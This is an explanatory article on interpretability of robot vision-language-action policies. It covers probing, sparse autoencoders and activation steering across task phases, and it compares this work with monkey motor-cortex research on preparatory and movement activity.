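# When a Robot Policy's Internal Representations Matter: Interpretability Across the Phases of a Task

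## Robot policies, task phases and what it means to represent something

An embodied policy, or robot policy, is a trained neural network that turns what a physical or simulated robot senses into movements of its body. Interpretability researchers look inside these networks for information about the task, such as which object the robot should fetch or how far away it is, and try to work out what effect that information has. They usually report that a policy "represents" something, such as the target object, without specifying a stage of the task. But information that determines where the arm moves in one stage may have no effect in the next.

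One simulated robot task takes place in a small kitchen with two identical black bowls, one on the stove and one on a wooden cabinet. The robot is told to pick up the bowl on the stove and place it on a plate. The task comes from LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 such tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this scene because at the start only the wording of the instruction determines which bowl the robot should fetch. The arm moves toward the stove, closes its gripper on the bowl, carries the bowl across and sets it down. One complete run is called an episode, or rollout, and its phases here are reach, grasp, transport and place. In the paper's runs, the gripper closed on the bowl after a median of 37 to 51 control steps, out of at most 220.

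A researcher may be able to read "stove bowl", as opposed to "cabinet bowl", from the network's internal values at every step of the run, even if the information doesn't matter at every step. It must matter at the start of the reach, because nothing else determines which way the arm should go. During transport, the bowl is already in the gripper, and the arm needs the position of the plate. The network may still hold "stove bowl" with no effect on the arm, hold it in a different form, or put it to a new use, such as recovering the right bowl after a slip. The readout could succeed in any of these cases. This raises the question of whether a claim about what a policy represents should be time-indexed, meaning that it states the phase or moment in which it holds.

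Neuroscientists studying movement faced the same question long before roboticists did. They found neurons in the motor cortex whose firing depended on an upcoming arm movement well before the arm began to move, and they had to explain why this activity did not trigger the movement immediately. Part of their answer was that preparing and making a movement involve largely separate patterns of activity. This finding is the main reason to suspect that time matters in artificial controllers too.

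### From images and words to movement

Most of the evidence from robots concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, built by the company Physical Intelligence. Its larger part, the backbone, is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that was trained on images and text before any robot data. The backbone processes the camera views, the joint positions and the instruction. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses the backbone's internal values to generate the movement. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a trajectory of 50 future actions, using a method called flow matching.

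Such a run of future actions is called an action chunk. On a robot that takes 50 control steps a second, π0.7's chunk covers one second of motion. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 actions before it switches to a new chunk computed from newer images. Other VLAs, such as OpenVLA, have no separate action expert. OpenVLA divides actions into discrete tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words (*STVLA*, 2026). This difference matters to anyone looking for information inside the network. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenVLA computes its action from the last layer alone, whereas an action expert can use the backbone's intermediate layers directly.

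Either way, the policy works in a closed loop, where each action changes what the cameras show next. Small changes in behaviour can therefore accumulate over a rollout, and the scene gradually provides more evidence about the task. Li and colleagues measured this in the kitchen with two earlier Physical Intelligence models, π0 and π0.5. They fed each backbone the images with an empty instruction and trained a classifier to tell from the result which bowl the robot was fetching. At step 0 the scenes were identical, so the classifier had no evidence to use. By step 10, only the third time the robot had queried the policy, it was right in 96% of cases for π0 and 100% for π0.5. The arm had not touched anything yet, but its position was already enough to identify the task. From then on, the network receives the information "stove bowl" from both the words and the images, and the policies soon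 stop acting on the words even though they still process them.

### What carries over between queries

Many VLAs keep nothing in the network from one query to the next. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier models received only the current observation, and according to *MemJev* (2026), many still rely on that or on a short visual history. Such a policy works out "stove bowl" again at every query, from the images and the unchanged instruction, rather than storing it over the episode. If a readout finds the instructed bowl at step 150, it may have found little more than a word in the input for that query.

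The same goes for the policy's place in the task. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that in MolmoBot, a VLA trained in simulation, the action expert's internal values fall into separate clusters for reach, grasp, transport and place. MolmoBot receives no record of its previous actions, so it has to infer the phase anew for each chunk of actions.

Other policies receive some of the recent past. π0.7 takes up to six frames from each camera, one second apart, a history that Ai and colleagues added to the design of π0.5 and π0.6. HAMLET, another VLA, looks back over eight steps. *ReMem-VLA* (2026) observes that policies with a fixed window lose anything older than the window. Some policies keep a compact memory. MemoryVLA, for example, retrieves entries from a bank of limited size and merges similar neighbours when the bank is full. *Streaming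 Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between supplying past frames and learning a memory. The system of Torne and colleagues combines both approaches. It takes up to 54 seconds of past frames and also writes itself a running summary in plain language, which can cover tasks of up to 15 minutes.

Policies need memory in practice because, as *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) argues, two moments with identical camera images can call for different actions. On RoboMME, a benchmark of sixteen tasks that depend on memory, *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a mean success rate of 49.2% with a combined memory and 17.9% without any. A policy with a memory can also store information that has no effect on the current chunk and use it in a later phase, which is closer to what a brain does when it prepares a movement. A policy without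 one cannot keep such idle information for later, because each query starts again from the inputs.

### Three tools

A network's activation at a given layer is the long list of numbers it computes there for a given input. Researchers study activations mainly with probes, sparse autoencoders and steering.

A probe is a simple model that reads a quantity from an activation. The usual kind is linear: for an activation a, it computes

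ŷ = w · a + b

where w is a list of weights as long as a, b is a constant and ŷ is the estimate. To fit it, researchers record activations over many rollouts, label each with the true value (the distance to the bowl, say) and choose w and b so that the estimates come as close to the labels as possible. They then test the probe on rollouts that it has not seen. When the question is which of two bowls, the sign of ŷ can serve as the answer. If the probe does well, the quantity is decodable. A more flexible probe needs a check, because with enough parameters it can fit even random labels. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, therefore trained some probes on shuffled labels as well, and these did far worse than probes with the true ones.

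A probe finds only what the researcher chose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, summarised in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), is that networks represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons. An SAE is meant to separate these concepts. Its encoder turns the activation a into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions, a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … . Each direction d is an SAE feature, and its weight f is how strongly the feature is active. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs, with four or eight times as many features as the activation has entries and at most 64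 of them active at once. They matched features to 79 concepts of motion, objects and space by comparing how strongly each feature was active in tasks with and without the concept.

Steering means editing activations while the policy runs, in order to change its behaviour. The simplest edit adds a direction v with some strength α:

a′ = a + αv

The direction may be an SAE feature or the weights of a probe. To raise a linear probe's reading by Δ, one adds (Δ / ‖w‖²) w, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights; multiplying out w · a′ + b confirms that the reading rises by exactly Δ. Buurmeijer and colleagues use this edit because it is the smallest that works. They apply it only when the reading leaves a preset range. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, had earlier changed properties such as speed and direction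 of motion by editing activations in π0 and OpenVLA, in LIBERO and on a physical UR5 arm.

### Decodable, responsive, used

"The policy represents the stove bowl" can mean at least three things, and Bhardwaj and colleagues give each a test. The weakest is that a probe can decode the target on ordinary rollouts. A stronger claim is that the same probe, without retraining, follows the target when the researcher changes the relevant input: swap "stove" for "cabinet" in the instruction, leave the images alone, and the reading should switch too. The claim of causal use is stronger again. Here, changing the represented information inside the network changes what the robot does, ideally in the way that a real change of instruction would. (Whether anything short of use deserves the word "represent" is a matter of dispute among philosophers.)

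Decoding a quantity from a policy's activations does not show that the policy uses it. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear probe on π0.5 to read task progress, defined as the fraction of the trajectory that remains. The probe explained 95% of the variance. But its output hardly changed when they put a different object into the instruction, so that the movements on camera no longer served the task. It had apparently learned to read progress from the images alone. A second probe, at a deeper layer and trained partly on swapped instructions, did respond to the swap, though it explained only 33% of the variance on ordinary rollouts. Steering along the first probe's direction did not make the policy act as if it were further along. This is weak evidence that the policy doesn't use progress information, because probes at later layers did not detect the edit. The experiment tested only one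 direction at one early layer, and the policy may well use progress information that it holds elsewhere.

Another experiment separates responsiveness from use more sharply. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured success rates between 92% and 99% for π0.5 on LIBERO's four task suites. They then kept the scenes of the Object suite fixed and changed the instruction to ask for a different object in plain view. Linear probes identified the newly requested object almost perfectly, both in π0.5 and in GR00T N1.7, a VLA from another family. Yet π0.5 headed for the original object in 86.5% of trials and for the requested object in 13.0%; for GR00T N1.7 the figures were 96.5% and 1.3%. The instruction still affected π0.5's behaviour, since replacing all of it with a random sentence cut success on the same suite from 98.2% to 64.9%. The target's identity was in the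 activations and followed the instruction, but it seldom determined which object the gripper closed on. Anyone claiming that a policy uses some information therefore has to specify which aspect of the behaviour that information controls.

### What an average over the episode hides

Researchers often collect activations from all steps of a rollout, fit one probe or apply one edit, and report one number. Any of the three claims can hold in one phase and fail in another, and that number may not show the difference.

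In MolmoBot, the distance to the target can be decoded from two nearly unrelated directions, one for the approach and one for the last 15 centimetres. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that a single probe for the full range did worse than separate probes for each range. Someone who fitted only the single probe would have seen a somewhat noisy code for distance and missed that the code changes as the robot nears the grasp.

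A lack of responsiveness can go unnoticed in the same way. In the two-bowl kitchen, a probe for the target can succeed at step 0 only by relying on the instruction. From about step 10, the arm's position would predict the target just as well, and most of the training examples come from after that point. A single probe trained on the whole episode could therefore rely mainly on the arm and still score very well on ordinary rollouts.

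As a hypothetical example of causal use, suppose a rollout contains 40 queries, and editing "stove" into "cabinet" redirects the arm at each of the first three and at none of the rest. Averaged over the rollout, the edit works 7.5% of the time. A policy in which it worked 7.5% of the time at every query would get the same score, so the average can't distinguish information that is decisive early and then unused from information that has a weak effect throughout. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) reports this kind of variation in real VLAs for the instruction, whose influence differs from step to step.

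The problem can occur even within a single query. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 actions of a chunk before passing them through an SAE. The reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variance, but averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. When they put the reconstruction back into the running policy, success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

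Results split by phase can be hard to interpret because an edit can lose its effect for reasons outside the network. Buurmeijer and colleagues allow for this in their definitions, which don't require a feature to be readable or controllable at every step. Early in the run, the robot may not yet have settled on a type of grasp, and no later edit can undo a choice it has already carried out. For example, once the robot has put the stove bowl on the plate, changing "stove" to "cabinet" inside the network cannot change which bowl it fetched, regardless of how the policy encodes that choice.

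## Separate activity patterns for preparing and making a movement

To study how the brain prepares a movement, neuroscientists make an animal wait between learning where to reach and actually reaching. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016) used a typical version of this delayed-reach task with two rhesus macaques. The monkey starts a trial by touching a point in the middle of a screen and holding its hand there for about half a second. A target then appears 13 centimetres away in one of eight directions. The monkey must keep its hand still for a delay of up to one second, until the target changes size or position, which is the go cue. It then has to start moving within half a second and hold its hand on the target for 600 milliseconds to earn juice. Both monkeys typically started moving about a quarter of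 a second after the cue.

Many neurons in the motor cortex are already active during the delay. Elsayed and colleagues recorded from two neighbouring areas, the primary motor cortex (M1) and the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd), which both send fibres to the spinal cord. Within about 150 milliseconds of the target's appearance, the neurons' firing rates depend on its direction. For example, a neuron may fire fastest when the target is on the right and slowest when it is on the left. Neuroscientists call this dependence the neuron's tuning. Yet the arm muscles show essentially no change, and the hand stays still. This is puzzling because these neurons are only a connection or two away from the muscles.

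Preparatory activity does matter for the movement. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2010), in *Cortical Preparatory Activity*, cite earlier experiments in which it predicted how quickly a monkey reacted and how its movements varied from trial to trial. Disrupting the activity delayed the start of the movement.

Churchland and colleagues found that neurons' tuning while a monkey prepared a reach was, on average, only weakly correlated with their tuning during the reach. The usual explanation of preparatory activity, which goes back to the 1970s, predicted that the two would be similar. It held that preparatory activity is a weak version of movement activity, so a neuron that will fire strongly during a rightward reach fires a little while the monkey prepares one, and the arm moves only when the activity crosses a threshold. The study used three monkeys, whose reaches differed in direction,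 distance and speed or, for one monkey, followed curved paths around virtual barriers. For each neuron, Churchland and colleagues averaged the firing rate over the preparatory epoch (the part of the trial before the go cue) for every kind of reach, did the same for the time around the movement, and correlated the two lists. A neuron that kept its tuning would have a correlation near 1. One neuron reached 0.72, but others had clearly negative values, and the means in the four data sets were 0.21, 0.19, 0.06 and 0.13.

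The small positive correlation helps explain why the older view seemed right. When researchers average over many neurons, the differences between individual neurons cancel out and the weak agreement remains. But that agreement had almost disappeared by the time the hand began to move.

Another possibility was an inhibitory gate, a group of neurons that suppresses the output of the motor cortex until the go cue. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* (2013) looked for such neurons in M1 and did not find them, although it could have missed a rare or hard-to-record group.

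### Activity that cancels out

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed an explanation that needs neither a threshold nor a gate. Muscle activity depends on a weighted combination of many neurons' firing rates, and some changes in those rates cancel in the sum. In the simplest version,

m = Wr

where r is the list of firing rates, m is the list of muscle activities and W is a table of weights for how strongly each neuron drives each muscle. If the rates change by Δr, muscle activity changes by WΔr. The changes for which WΔr = 0 make up the null space of W.

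In a simple example, two neurons drive one muscle, with m = r₁ + r₂, and both neurons start at 10 spikes per second, so m = 20. If the first neuron speeds up by 3 and the second slows down by 3, the change is (3, −3), the rates become 13 and 7, and m is still 20. If both speed up by 3, the change is (3, 3) and m rises by 6. The direction (1, −1) is therefore output-null, and (1, 1) is output-potent. The first neuron speeds up by 3 in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from its firing rate alone whether the muscle will contract. Most changes combine the two directions. For example, (5, 1) is (2, −2) plus (3, 3), and only the (3, 3) part affects the muscle.

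There are many null directions because the motor cortex has far more neurons than the arm has muscles. With 100 neurons and 10 muscles, for example, at least 90 independent directions of change in neural activity leave every muscle unaffected. Activity along those directions can carry a lot of information about the coming reach while the arm stays still.

To test this, Kaufman and colleagues estimated W by linear regression from neural and muscle activity during the movement, because they could not trace the actual connections. They then used the null and potent directions of the fitted W to examine activity from the delay. This activity differed between reaches more strongly in the null directions than in the potent ones, so the differences largely cancelled in the predicted muscle activity. If a gate or a threshold had been holding the arm still, delay activity could have been full of potent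 patterns, and the fitted W would have predicted muscle activity that never occurred. They also found evidence of a similar arrangement between PMd and M1, which could explain why preparatory activity is weaker in M1.

The test depends on how well W describes the real connection. A regression finds patterns of neural activity that accompany muscle activity, but those patterns may not cause it. The regression also assumes that the relationship is linear and is the same during the delay and the reach. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (2024), a study of mice trained to lick, instead defines the movement directions by their similarity to activity in the brain nuclei that drive licking.

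Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, considered the model potentially very important but argued that it appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, challenge it more specifically with evidence from eye movements. They recorded from the part of the monkey's frontal eye fields that helps the eyes follow a moving object. Preparatory changes in firing rate there predicted the later movement, which they take as evidence against the null-space explanation. They propose that the area's output sets a gain, or how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. While the monkey stares at a fixed point, the gain can rise without moving the eyes because there is no visual motion to multiply. So even if null directions explain how the arm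 stays still, the brain may not use them for every kind of movement.

### The same neurons in different patterns

We can't infer from the null-space result how delay activity relates to movement activity as a whole, because the motor cortex uses null directions during movement too. In the two-neuron example, suppose that activity during the reach varies between targets by up to 5 spikes per second along (1, −1) and, independently, by up to 2 along (1, 1). Delay activity of (3, −3) would have no effect on the muscle, but it would lie along the direction in which movement activity varies most. Elsayed and colleagues found that preparation and movement share hardly any directions, whereas Kaufman and colleagues had assumed that preparation uses some of the same directions as movement.

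They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other. Their preparatory epoch was the 300 milliseconds starting 150 milliseconds after the target appeared. Their movement epoch was the 300 milliseconds starting 50 milliseconds before the hand moved, about when muscle activity starts to change. They used only trials with a delay of more than 450 milliseconds, so the preparatory epoch always ended before the go cue.

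One analysis measured the correlation between pairs of neurons in each epoch, meaning how closely their firing rates rose and fell together across the eight reaches. A pair's correlation during preparation explained only 11% of the variance in correlations during movement for one monkey and 9% for the other. If the motor cortex had used the same patterns throughout, pairs that were correlated during preparation should have tended to stay correlated during movement.

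Most neurons were active in both epochs, and a statistical test showed no sign of separate groups for preparing the reach and making it. The correlations changed just as much when Elsayed and colleagues kept only neurons with strong tuning in both epochs, so the change doesn't seem to come from separate groups. PMd neurons contributed slightly more to the preparatory patterns and M1 neurons slightly more to the movement patterns, but most neurons contributed to both.

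The same neurons therefore perform two computations at different times, and a neuron's tuning during the delay need not predict its tuning during the reach. Elsayed and colleagues point out that researchers often train a decoder on neural activity from one phase of a task and use it to interpret another, which makes sense only if the two phases share activity patterns. The same caution would apply to a probe trained on a robot policy's activations during a reach and then used during transport, if those activations changed in a similar way.

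Elsayed and colleagues then used principal component analysis to compare activity patterns across the whole population. This method finds the direction in which the patterns vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. Before the analysis, they took each neuron's firing rate at each moment and subtracted its average at that moment over all the reaches. They also scaled the rates so that strongly responding neurons would not dominate. *Uncertainty Shapes Neural Dynamics in Motor Cortex During Reaching* (2025), which uses the same two steps, explains that the subtraction makes the analysis capture activity related to the direction of the reach. Because the subtraction removes activity that is the same for every reach, "variance" here means differences between reaches, and the finding of separate patterns applies only to those differences.

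They fitted the components to each epoch separately. The top ten preparatory components captured most of the variance in the preparatory epoch, which they were fitted to do, but very little in the movement epoch. Likewise, the top ten movement components captured very little of the preparatory variance. The directions in which activity varied during the delay were therefore nearly at right angles to those in which it varied during the reach. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review by Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, still presents this arrangement, together with the null-space hypothesis, as the account of how the brain keeps preparation from causing movement.

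### The alignment index

Elsayed and colleagues summarised the overlap in a single number, the alignment index. It is the share of one epoch's variance that the other epoch's main components capture, relative to the most that any equal number of components could capture:

A = (preparatory variance captured by the top k movement components) / (preparatory variance captured by the top k preparatory components)

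In matrix form, as *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) also writes it for a different comparison, this is

A = Tr(DᵀCD) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₖ)

where C is the covariance matrix of the preparatory activity, the columns of D are the top k movement components, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the σ's are the k largest singular values of C, which for a covariance matrix are the variances along its own top components. If the epochs share no directions, A is 0. If the movement components capture as much preparatory variance as the preparatory components do, A is 1. Elsayed and colleagues used k = 10.

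A small case with k = 1 shows how this works. Two neurons respond to two targets, and we write each response as a deviation from the neuron's average. During the delay, the pattern is (3, −3) for the right target and (−3, 3) for the left. The variance is 3² + 3² = 18, all of it along (1, −1), so the denominator is 18. The numerator depends on what the neurons do during the reach:

| Patterns during the reach (right; left) | Main movement direction | Preparatory variance it captures | A |
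|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3); (−3, −3) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0); (−4, 0) | (1, 0) | 9 | 0.5 |
| (5, −5); (−5, 5) | (1, −1) | 18 | 1 |

For the patterns in the top row, the correlation between the two neurons changes from −1 during the delay to +1 during the reach. This change appears only when we look at the two neurons together, since both are equally active in both epochs and the first has the same tuning throughout.

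The index also shows why Elsayed and colleagues' finding is stronger than the null-space result. In the earlier example, movement activity varied mainly along (1, −1) and less along (1, 1), so the main movement direction is (1, −1). Delay activity of (3, −3) then gives A = 1, even though it has no effect on the muscle. Preparatory activity can therefore be output-null and still overlap completely with the main movement pattern. But if preparatory activity lies at right angles to every direction that movement activity uses, it must also lie at right angles to those that drive the muscles. Elsayed and colleagues found the same separation when they reanalysed Kaufman and colleagues' data.

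The value of the index depends on k. With two neurons and k = 2, the movement components cover every possible direction, so A is always 1. The choice of k also varies between studies. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* (2025), for example, uses four components to compare planning and movement. An index of 0.2 from one study and 0.4 from another may therefore be weak evidence about which brain area separates its computations more.

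### Could the separation arise by chance?

For both monkeys, the index was close to zero. But an index can be low simply because there are many neurons. Two random directions in the activity space of a hundred neurons are almost always nearly perpendicular, which is seldom true of two random lines on a sheet of paper. Ten random directions in the space of 127 neurons would capture on average 10/127, or about 8%, of the preparatory variance, so a low index could arise by chance.

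Real neural activity isn't spread evenly over all the available directions, so this calculation exaggerates the problem. Elsayed and colleagues built a more realistic baseline from the covariance between neurons over the whole task. They drew 10,000 random sets of directions, favouring those in which the recorded activity varied most, and computed the alignment index for each draw. In the two-neuron example with A = 0, activity over the whole task varies equally in every direction, and random directions give an average index of 0.5. In both monkeys, the true index was significantly lower than the baseline (P < 0.001), so the real patterns overlap less than random ones would. The researchers had expected the link between preparing a reach and making it to increase the overlap, if anything.

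Four existing models of the motor cortex all showed more overlap on the index than the monkeys did. Earlier electrode-array recordings, from a task with many straight and curved reaches, again showed less overlap than the random baseline.

Matching the covariance between neurons doesn't account for other simple properties of the data. Firing rates change smoothly over time, so activity is similar at neighbouring moments but may differ at distant ones. Similar reaches also evoke similar activity. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, argued that such properties can together produce patterns that look like a discovery about the population. They proposed testing this with surrogate data, which are artificial recordings that keep the real data's averages and its covariances across times, neurons and reaches, but are otherwise as random as possible. The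 researcher runs the same analysis on many surrogate recordings. If 300 out of 1,000 give an alignment index as low as the real one, the simpler properties are enough to explain it, but if only 2 do, they probably aren't.

Elsayed and Cunningham applied the method to a finding about the prefrontal cortex and to one about how motor cortex activity evolves during a reach. They did not apply it to the separation between preparation and movement, but we can roughly estimate how smoothness would affect the alignment index. It would let activity drift until the two epochs were unrelated, which should lower the index to about the level of random directions. Smoothness would not obviously explain why the index fell below that level in both monkeys.

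Noise can also lower the index. Principal components fitted to a limited number of trials partly fit the random fluctuations in those trials. The preparatory components therefore capture more variance in the data they were fitted to than they would in new preparatory trials, which raises the denominator and lowers A. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* addresses this bias with cross-validation, using separate trials to fit its baseline components. Elsayed and colleagues averaged each neuron's response over many trials, which reduces the noise but doesn't entirely remove the bias.

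### How preparation predicts the movement

If preparation and movement use unrelated directions, how could preparation help movement? Elsayed and colleagues distinguished two possibilities. The computations could be independent, in which case a reach's place among the preparatory patterns would not help predict its place among the movement patterns. Or they could be linked, with information moving from the preparatory directions to the movement directions in an orderly way.

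To find out, they looked for two sets of directions at right angles to each other, chosen to capture as much of each epoch's variance as possible. Two preparatory directions captured 68% and 70% of the preparatory variance in the two monkeys, and four movement directions captured 66% and 73% of the movement variance. The method did not require activity along either set to be low in the other epoch, but it largely was. The two sets define the preparatory subspace and the movement (or execution) subspace.

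They then used a linear formula to predict activity in the movement subspace, 100 milliseconds after the hand began to move, from activity in the preparatory subspace before the go cue. The formula explained 95% of the variance in one monkey and 97% in the other, and it also worked well for reaches that they had left out when fitting it. So although the patterns change almost completely, the relationships between the reaches are preserved, and the preparatory pattern for a given target can be used to predict much of the movement pattern that follows.

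These figures do not establish that preparatory activity influences movement activity. The eight targets lie on a circle, so two numbers (horizontal and vertical position) are enough to specify each one. If the preparatory subspace and the movement subspace each contained a simple code for the target's position, a linear formula could convert one into the other very accurately, even if neither influenced the other. The earlier evidence that disrupting preparatory activity delays the movement is a stronger reason to believe in a causal link. Other experiments are needed to determine what triggers the transfer from one subspace to the other and what happens when the target moves mid-reach.

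### Does the change follow time or the task?

*Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* (2025) estimated the subspace at each moment of a trial and found that it shifted progressively. When an instruction appeared, the subspace also moved briefly towards the one that the neurons occupy at that moment in the trial. Dividing the activity into "preparation" and "movement" is therefore a coarse summary of a more gradual change, and comparing only two windows can make the motor cortex appear to switch once between exactly two sets of patterns.

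The alignment index isn't specific to comparisons across time either. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* uses it to compare activity related to a participant's own character with activity related to the prey they have chosen. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare different ways of controlling the same muscles.

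In their task, two monkeys pushed forward on a handle that could not move. The force controlled the height of a Pac-Man figure on a screen, and the monkeys had to keep the figure on a scrolling path of dots. Some paths were flat, some rose or fell slowly, and others went up and down quickly. On slow paths, the monkeys mostly corrected errors as they arose. On fast paths, they had to rely more on a learned pattern of force, because corrections would come too late. All the paths involved pushing in the same direction with similar ranges of force, so the subspaces should have stayed much the same if they depended only on which muscles were at work.

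The index averaged 0.85 across comparisons between types of path for the individual motor units that Amematsro and colleagues recorded in one monkey's muscles. In M1, the index varied with the types compared. It was 0.81 in both monkeys for slow waves and slow ramps, but 0.14 in one monkey and 0.35 in the other for flat paths and fast waves. It also took more than 75 principal components to account for 90% of the variance in M1 activity, compared with 4 for the motor units.

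Amematsro and colleagues conclude that the motor cortex uses different directions for different subskills and reuses the same directions when a subskill recurs. For example, activity during the rising part of a slow wave resembled activity during a slow upward ramp. The situation therefore predicts which patterns are in use better than the time since the start of the trial does. The delayed-reach task can't distinguish the two, because the monkey always prepares first and then moves.

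## How preparation becomes movement and how it is revised

Preparatory activity predicts movement activity well, even though the two lie in different subspaces. One explanation treats the motor cortex as a dynamical system, meaning a system whose current state and inputs determine how it changes next. Almani and colleagues write this as

τ dh/dt = f(h) + s(t)

where h is the activity of all the neurons, f describes how they affect one another, s(t) is the input from elsewhere and τ sets how fast everything changes. If f and s are the same for every reach, h follows a path that depends only on where it starts. The brain could then select a reach by selecting the starting state, and preparing the reach would mean bringing h to that state.

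Churchland and colleagues proposed this account in 2010. Under it, a neuron's delay activity is one part of a starting state and need not represent the direction or speed of the reach, which would explain why it resembles the neuron's later activity so little. They found that the relationship between preparatory and movement activity explained preparatory responses better than traditional tuning models did.

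As a simple example, suppose the state consists of two numbers, x and y, and only y drives the arm, to the right when positive and to the left when negative. During the delay the state stays at (a, 0), so the arm doesn't move, whatever the value of a. The state then starts to rotate at speed ω. After a time t it is (a cos ωt, a sin ωt), so the drive to the arm is a sin ωt. With a = 2, the drive is first to the right, rises to 2, falls and then reverses, which brakes the movement. With a = −2, the drive is equally strong but in the opposite direction at each moment, and with a = 1 it is half as strong as with a = 2. The rotation is the same in all three cases, and only the starting state differs.

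Churchland and colleagues reported such a change in 2012. Activity was fairly stable during preparation and became strongly rotational just before the movement, according to the summary in *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* (Kaufman, Seely and colleagues, 2016).

Unlike in the recordings, the preparatory state in the example lies along x, which the rotation also uses. Lara, Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex*, point out the same overlap in earlier dynamical models. To match the recordings, the example would need a third number that holds the value a during the delay, passes it to x as the movement begins and then returns to zero. The starting-state account is therefore compatible with separate subspaces but does not predict them.

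### A large signal for when to move

If the starting state determines which reach the monkey makes, something else has to determine when the reach begins. Kaufman, Seely and colleagues looked for directions of neural activity that changed over time in the same way for every reach, as well as directions that distinguished the reaches. Two monkeys made straight and curved reaches of different lengths and speeds, with 27 combinations of targets and barriers in most data sets and 108 in one.

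In all six data sets, the largest component of the activity hardly depended on the reach. On average, 94% of its variance was common to all reaches. It changed abruptly about 150 milliseconds before the hand moved, 50 to 100 milliseconds before muscle activity began to change. Together, the components mostly common to all reaches made up 49% to 77% of the variance that the analysis captured. Elsayed and colleagues' finding of separate subspaces excludes this shared activity, which may be half or more of what the neurons were doing.

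The component's timing also predicted when the monkey would move on a single trial. Kaufman and colleagues compared the time at which the component passed the halfway point of its rise with the reaction time. The correlation was about 0.8, both after a delay of 500 milliseconds and with no delay, so the component's timing accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in reaction times. A response locked to the go cue could not have produced this correlation. The component also did not simply track hand speed, since its size was unrelated to peak speed in one monkey and tended to be smaller for faster reaches in the other.

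One explanation comes from an artificial network trained to produce the monkeys' muscle activity. The network received one input that specified the reach and a trigger input that was the same for every reach, and it developed a component very similar to the brain's signal. Kaufman and colleagues do not know whether the brain's signal arises in the same way. The signal predicts movement onset well, but that doesn't show that it starts the movement.

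Nearly every recorded neuron carried some information about which reach the monkey made, so the timing signal did not belong to a separate group of cells. The signals for timing and movement type may be more separate in mice. *Movement-specific signaling is differentially distributed across motor cortex* reports that most neurons in a deep layer of the motor cortex responded the same way whether the mouse pushed or pulled with its forelimb, and only a minority responded differently. In either species, a large change in activity at the start of a movement may carry little information about which movement it is.

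### Preparation without an imposed delay

Outside the laboratory, an animal seldom has to hold still for a second between seeing a target and reaching for it. Delay activity could therefore be an artefact of the experiment. It might serve to hold back the movement until the go cue, or it might be a useful extra that the brain skips when there is no time. Lara, Elsayed and colleagues tested these possibilities by training two monkeys on three versions of the same reach, mixed at random:

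| Version | When the monkey could move | Mean reaction time in the two monkeys | Activity in the preparatory subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued | At a go cue, after a delay | 253 and 235 ms after the cue | Rose when the target appeared and lasted through the delay |
| Self-initiated | At any time, with more juice for waiting up to 1.2 seconds | 935 and 996 ms after the target appeared | Weak at first, then grew as the movement approached |
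| Rapid | At once, to catch a target moving towards the edge of the screen | 205 and 192 ms after the target appeared | Rose quickly and collapsed just before the movement |

The comparison depends on using the same subspaces for all three versions of the task. Lara and colleagues found these subspaces from the cued trials alone. Twelve preparatory directions captured 80% of the variance during the delay in one monkey and 72% in the other, but only 3% and 4% during the movement. They then measured activity along the same directions in the other two versions, where the method did not require preparatory activity to appear.

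Preparatory activity appeared in both the self-initiated and the rapid versions of the task. In the self-initiated version, it grew as the movement approached, though it should have faded if its role was to hold the arm back. In the rapid version, it began only 33 milliseconds before movement activity in one monkey and 42 in the other. It was brief but had nearly its usual form. Just before the hand moved, the way it varied with the target correlated with the pattern on cued trials at 0.99 and 0.91 in the two monkeys. The result also held when Lara and colleagues kept only the faster half of the rapid reaches, so a few slow trials with time to prepare do not explain it.

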